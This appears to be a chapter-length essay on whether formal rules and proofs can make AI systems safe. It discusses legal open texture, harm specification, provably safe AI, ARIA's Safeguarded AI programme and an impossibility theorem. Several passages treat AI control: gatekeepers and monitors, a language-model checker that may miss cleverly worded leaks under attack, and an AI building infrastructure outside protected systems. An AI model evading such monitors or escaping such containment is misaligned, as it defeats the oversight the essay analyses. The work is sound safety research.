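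*Expert review* remains necessary because only people can decide what an ambiguous sentence should mean. They can do this during translation. Dantas and colleagues report that nl2spec, a tool for translating English into formulas about the order of events, was correct 44.4% of the time by itself and 86.11% when people helped resolve ambiguities. But reviewers miss errors, especially when they already know what a formula is supposed to express. They will probably notice more if they judge the generated examples themselves before seeing the rule's verdicts.

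### Terms without a fixed boundary

All these checks assume that someone knows what the rule was supposed to mean, but legislation often contains terms whose meaning nobody has fully settled. The best-known attempt to turn a statute into rules is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published in 1986. They wrote a large part of the 1981 Act as a Prolog program that could determine whether a person was a British citizen and explain why. Under one section, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. Without the dates, this becomes:

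```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), parent(P,X), citizen(P).
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), parent(P,X), settled(P).
```

The program was written by trial and error, and later sections of the Act forced revisions to earlier rules. For example, the Act treats some citizens differently depending on how they became citizens, so the program had to record the section under which each person qualified.

Negation as failure was useful for newborn babies found abandoned in the country. The Act presumes that such a child was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Simplified, the rule is:

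```
citizen(X) :- found_abandoned(X), not born_elsewhere(X),
              not unqualified_parents(X).
```

In most of the office assistant's rules, the designers treated missing facts as false for convenience. Here Parliament chose that default to give the child the benefit of the doubt. If evidence about the parents turns up years later, the program withdraws its conclusion, but lawyers still have to decide whether the person should lose citizenship.

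Other terms had no such translation. An adult who applies for naturalisation must be "of good character" and know enough English, Welsh or Scottish Gaelic. Sergot and colleagues did not try to define good character. Their program could prompt the user to say whether the applicant met the condition, or output that he qualifies if he is of good character. They also suggested adding rules of thumb based on past decisions, though these rules would not cover every case.

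The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that all general rules have some terms like this. He called the feature *open texture*, a phrase he took from Friedrich Waismann. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that better drafting can't remove such doubts, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to weigh the quiet of the park against the child's enjoyment, since the lawmakers may have had no intention on this point.

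The office assistant has the same problem with `outside`. It is unclear whether the term covers a freelancer who works in the office three days a week and has a company mail address. A good defence of logical rules is that the program can ask a person in such cases and apply the rules to the answer. This makes the point of judgement visible, and the company can record who decided and why, so that the next person can decide similar cases the same way. The guarantee then depends on the answers. The assistant never emails a secret file to anyone who is an outsider according to the records or the responsible person.

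However, the program asks only where its designers expected doubt. If the records list the freelancer as staff because of their mail address, the assistant sends the file without asking. Hart's toy car is a problem because the people who wrote the rule didn't think of it.

Asking a person also takes time, so designers may let a language model answer instead. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with an assistant that handles one person's private and work messages. One rule forbids it to tell his manager why he is unavailable, and a language model decides whether a draft gives a reason. When the manager asked whether he was free that week, the first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. The rule blocked it, and the second draft gave only the days and times. The model may miss a cleverly worded reason. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that each such failure would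 breach his privacy and that the model's error rate under attack is unknown. A person may also be wrong, but can ask what the rule is for.

### Whether harm can be specified at all

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more general claim, that no specification of harm can ever be complete if harm is defined outside the system. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful and S the information in the specification. The *entropy* H(O) measures how uncertain we are about O before consulting the specification, and the *mutual information* I(O;S) measures how much the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's central theorem is:

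I(O;S) < H(O)

The proof sketch has two premises. First, O is external to the system, so it contains information the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would determine O completely. The two are incompatible, so some uncertainty always remains.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise already contains it. I(O;S) is defined as H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once we know S, so "the specification lacks information about O" and "I(O;S) is less than H(O)" are the same statement. External information is not necessarily missing from the specification. For example, management's decisions about two files and two people are external to the office assistant, but the designers can copy all four into a table. The premise is very plausible for harm in all areas of life, but the reasons to believe it are Hart's, and the information theory adds little to them.

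Young also argues from ambiguity. The *semantic entropy* of a term measures how widely people's interpretations of it vary. If half the staff take `outside` to mean "not employed here" and half take it to mean "has no business seeing salaries", the entropy is 1 bit. If the split is 90 to 10, it is about 0.47 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth if the semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument wrongly infers from H(O) > 0 that the specification must fall short. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, but a written record of the result captures all of it.

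A company can remove the ambiguity of `outside` by writing down one meaning, but it can't do the same for harm, because people outside the company would still disagree about what harms them. Young's example is a medical system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if the system could predict the outcomes perfectly, "minimise harm" would not determine the choice.

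None of this rules out useful partial specifications. Young proposes to rate systems by the ratio I(O;S)/H(O), where a lower ratio means a more dangerous system. But the ratio counts all errors alike, whether the rule blocks something harmless or permits something harmful. Suppose that an assistant proposes 100 emails, 10 of which are harmful:

| Rule | Harmful emails blocked | Harmless emails blocked | Ratio |
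|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 10 | 10 | 0.57 |
| narrow | 8 | 0 | 0.70 |
| refuse everything | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The narrow rule has the best ratio, but it is the only rule that lets harmful emails through. A specification can therefore be incomplete in Young's sense and still block every harmful email, if the designers accept some unnecessary refusals.

This works for a particular kind of harm, such as leaking a file, but not for harm in general, because a refusal can be harmful too. A hospital's assistant that withholds every test result leaks nothing, but a patient may die without the information. Young recommends systems that recognise their own uncertainty and act cautiously when it is high, which is compatible with strict rules for matters people can define. The office assistant's designers don't need to define harm to prove that it never emails `payroll` to Bob, as long as they don't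 present the result as a proof that the assistant is harmless.

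## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

The office assistant's designers can prove that it never emails `payroll` to Bob, because the claim concerns only emails that pass through one monitor. Some researchers hope to prove much more, for example that an advanced AI system in charge of a power grid won't cause a blackout. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the grid, and it holds for the real grid only if that description is accurate.

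### The case for provable safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control machines that are much more capable than people. They imagine computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens.

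The best argument for formal proofs is that they are easy to check, even when they were very hard to find. A small program can confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can ask an AI system they don't trust to write a program together with a proof that the program meets their specification, and run the program only if the proof passes.

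Until recently, such proofs took more work than most projects could spare. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a UK government research agency, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models received formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

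*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, extends the approach from programs to their effects on the world. It requires three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

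Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verification separately. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Specifications range from none to one that captures everything people want, and verification ranges from none through various kinds of testing to formal proof. A project can therefore aim high on one scale and low on another, for example by combining an audited model of a power grid and a full proof with a narrow specification, such as keeping the voltage within limits.

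### Three different claims

People on both sides of this dispute often run together three claims. For a delivery drone, they would be:

- The drone will never injure anyone. This is certainty about a physical outcome.
- In a stated model of the wind, the motors and the people below, the chance that the drone injures someone is at most one in a million per flight. This is a bound on risk relative to a model.
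- The drone's software never accepts a command without a valid signature. This is an exact guarantee about a software interface.

A simple inequality shows what separates the bound from a claim about real flights. Let ε be the proved bound, and suppose that the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most δ. Then:

real probability of injury ≤ ε + δ

A better proof can lower ε, but showing that δ is small requires evidence about drones, wind and people. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the real risk could be slightly over one in a thousand, and a proof with ε = 0 would hardly change that.

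Designers who don't trust any single model can prove the bound for a set of models. It then holds in reality if at least one model in the set is accurate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Nora Ammann calls for a modelling language that supports this by representing uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. A larger set is more likely to include an accurate model but gives a weaker bound, as with certain answers from an incomplete database.

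### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has the rules or the data to turn the relevant parts of the world into symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also verify properties of the simplified models their cars use, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

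Biology is much harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to predict what it does to a human body. Dickson notes that in 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the body's initial state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce more than a million petabytes.

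Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but doubts that it will soon supply the models, because human experts have worked on those for decades and an AI system at their level would mostly be like having more experts. He also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that a proof describes their machine, which may have manufacturing defects or hidden back doors, rather than a version without them.

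Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design.

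He added that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and speed v. If there is no friction, its energy E never changes:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² is at most E, so the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This limit holds forever, and we can prove it without calculating the weight's path.

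The spring example is a good answer to the claim that proofs about physical systems require full simulations. It also partly answers the objection about initial data, because the designer needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, not the exact position and speed. But the proof depends on a quantity that stays constant, and nobody knows of a comparable one that would show a virus to be harmless. A complete theory of particles doesn't help much either if no computer can apply it to a cell. Omohundro's reply therefore works for machines that engineers can keep simple, but it doesn't answer Dickson's argument about bodies and societies.

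The DNA synthesiser can fall on either side of this line. If it only has to refuse sequences on a list of known pathogens, the proof is about a program that compares strings, so it needs no model of the human body. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list. If the machine has to refuse all harmful DNA, Dickson's objections apply in full.

When another participant asked whether he wanted to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said that his focus was on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That goal is much closer to an exact guarantee about software, to which Dickson's points about biology barely apply. However, a program that is secure against attack may still harm other systems. A proof that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database would have to include a description of that database.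 An AI system could also build its own infrastructure outside the protected part. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge, and his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues against three reasons for relying on it more heavily.

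It is hard to prove things about a neural network directly. Even a small language model has a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The tools also can't treat those numbers as real numbers, because computers round them. In a common 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, so a theorem that assumes exact addition may be false of the program that runs.

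This is a strong objection to proofs about the network itself, but a separate program can check the network's output instead, as the office assistant's monitor does. For a power grid, such a program would test each proposed plan against the world model.

The plan would still be safe only in the model. Hatfield-Dodds says a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

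He is right that the problem moves, but moving it can help. People who list threats also rely on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down in a model opens them to criticism, much as an explicit domain closure axiom would have exposed the office assistant's missing file. A model's predictions can also turn out to be wrong while the system is running. Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, and control systems that can switch to a backup controller. This could work well for a power grid, which engineers measure constantly, but it is much less useful if the first sign of an error is an epidemic.

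Hatfield-Dodds also considers the proposal to use AI only to write verified tools. He supports building them but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will still use it and need to make it safe. It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer. These problems don't invalidate a proof about a tool, but the proof doesn't protect anyone from a system that doesn't use the tool.

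The table shows how the main objections affect each claim:

| Objection | Certainty about physical outcomes | Bound relative to a model | Exact software guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| no usable rules for biology or society | rules it out where people are involved | the proof stands, but the real risk may be much higher | little effect |
| no complete data on the initial state | rules it out for bodies and brains | the proof can cover a range of initial states, with a weaker bound | little effect, because the proof can cover every input |
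| neural networks are too large to verify | checking outputs instead still leaves the objections above | avoidable by checking outputs | avoidable by checking outputs |
| the machine may differ from the one in the proof | applies | applies | applies |

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. According to Ammann, the programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them.

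ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theory projects meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

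In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the second round of physical applications as well, though the existing teams could finish their projects.

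Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says events have disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This fits Hatfield-Dodds's worry about tools, since a gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally capable system without one.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA argues that exact guarantees are realistic here because a network attack consists only of bits. If a proof covers every possible input, an attacker has no unexpected input to try. HACMS, an American military research programme, has already shown that verified components can withstand expert attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

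Even these guarantees depend on a model. A compiler can introduce a fault into correct source code, and processor manuals are often ambiguous. ARIA's argument also excludes attacks that deceive employees, exploit incorrect settings, compromise suppliers or measure a device's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't involve phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. In its call, ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that parts assumed to work in a proof may fail in use. The teams will therefore work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for independent experts to attack it, and one to review the results.

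ARIA is still building its toolkit, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. In the most concrete result it describes, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA names no deployed AI system with a proved bound on physical risk, but it changed its priorities before anyone had properly tested such bounds, so this doesn't show that they can't be achieved. It has moved funding from bounds on physical risk towards exact guarantees about software, where the objections are weakest.

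### A general impossibility result

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that some limits apply however good the models become. They consider systems that answer questions or say "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim.
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance above zero of solving that problem too.

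Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. The proof resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every program stops. In the simplest case, the system A always gives the same answer to the same question and never runs forever. Consider a program G that asks A about G itself:

```
if A says "G always stops" then run forever
otherwise stop
```

If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever, so A's answer is false. A safe system can't give a false answer, so it must give some other answer, and G then stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer, so humans can solve a problem that A can't.

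The full proof also covers systems that sometimes run forever or answer at random. In that version, G receives a program P and a record of A's calculations. If the record is valid and A concludes in it that P always stops, G runs P on the same input and returns a different output from P's. Suppose there were a valid record in which A concludes that G always stops. Given G and that record as input, G would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible.

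Giving A the extra assumption that A is safe doesn't help, because the result is a new system with its own G. A similar argument applies to systems with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it will not stop within T steps, yet a safe system must answer "don't know" about that program unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps.

Panigrahy and Sharan then replace "never makes a false claim" with a condition on probabilities. If a system says "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same applies to "does not halt". They prove that for any system that meets this condition and always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 99%, yet the system always answers "don't know" when given that program.

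They call this a relaxation of safety, but for systems that answer at random it is not strictly weaker. Suppose a program certainly halts, and the system outputs "halts" half the time and "don't know" otherwise. The system never gives a false answer, but it violates the new condition because the program's probability of halting (1) is not within 0.25 of the system's probability of outputting "halts" (0.5).

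A more ordinary way to weaken safety is to allow a false claim at most once in a million attempts at any question. The conflict then disappears, but for a trivial reason. A system could almost always say "don't know", but once in a million attempts flip a coin and answer "yes" or "no". It would have some chance of solving every yes-or-no problem, so it would count as an AGI for such problems, and it would make a false claim about once in two million attempts. A better definition of AGI would exclude this system, perhaps by requiring an AGI to solve most problems reliably, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

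Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They also define "safe" to mean truthful, so a perfectly safe system could correctly answer questions about how to build a weapon. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a proof that a particular firewall works, or that a particular plan for a power grid meets its specification. It does show that a trusted verifier that never approves a bad program must fail to approve some programs that people can prove are good, so a gatekeeper would occasionally refuse a program unnecessarily.
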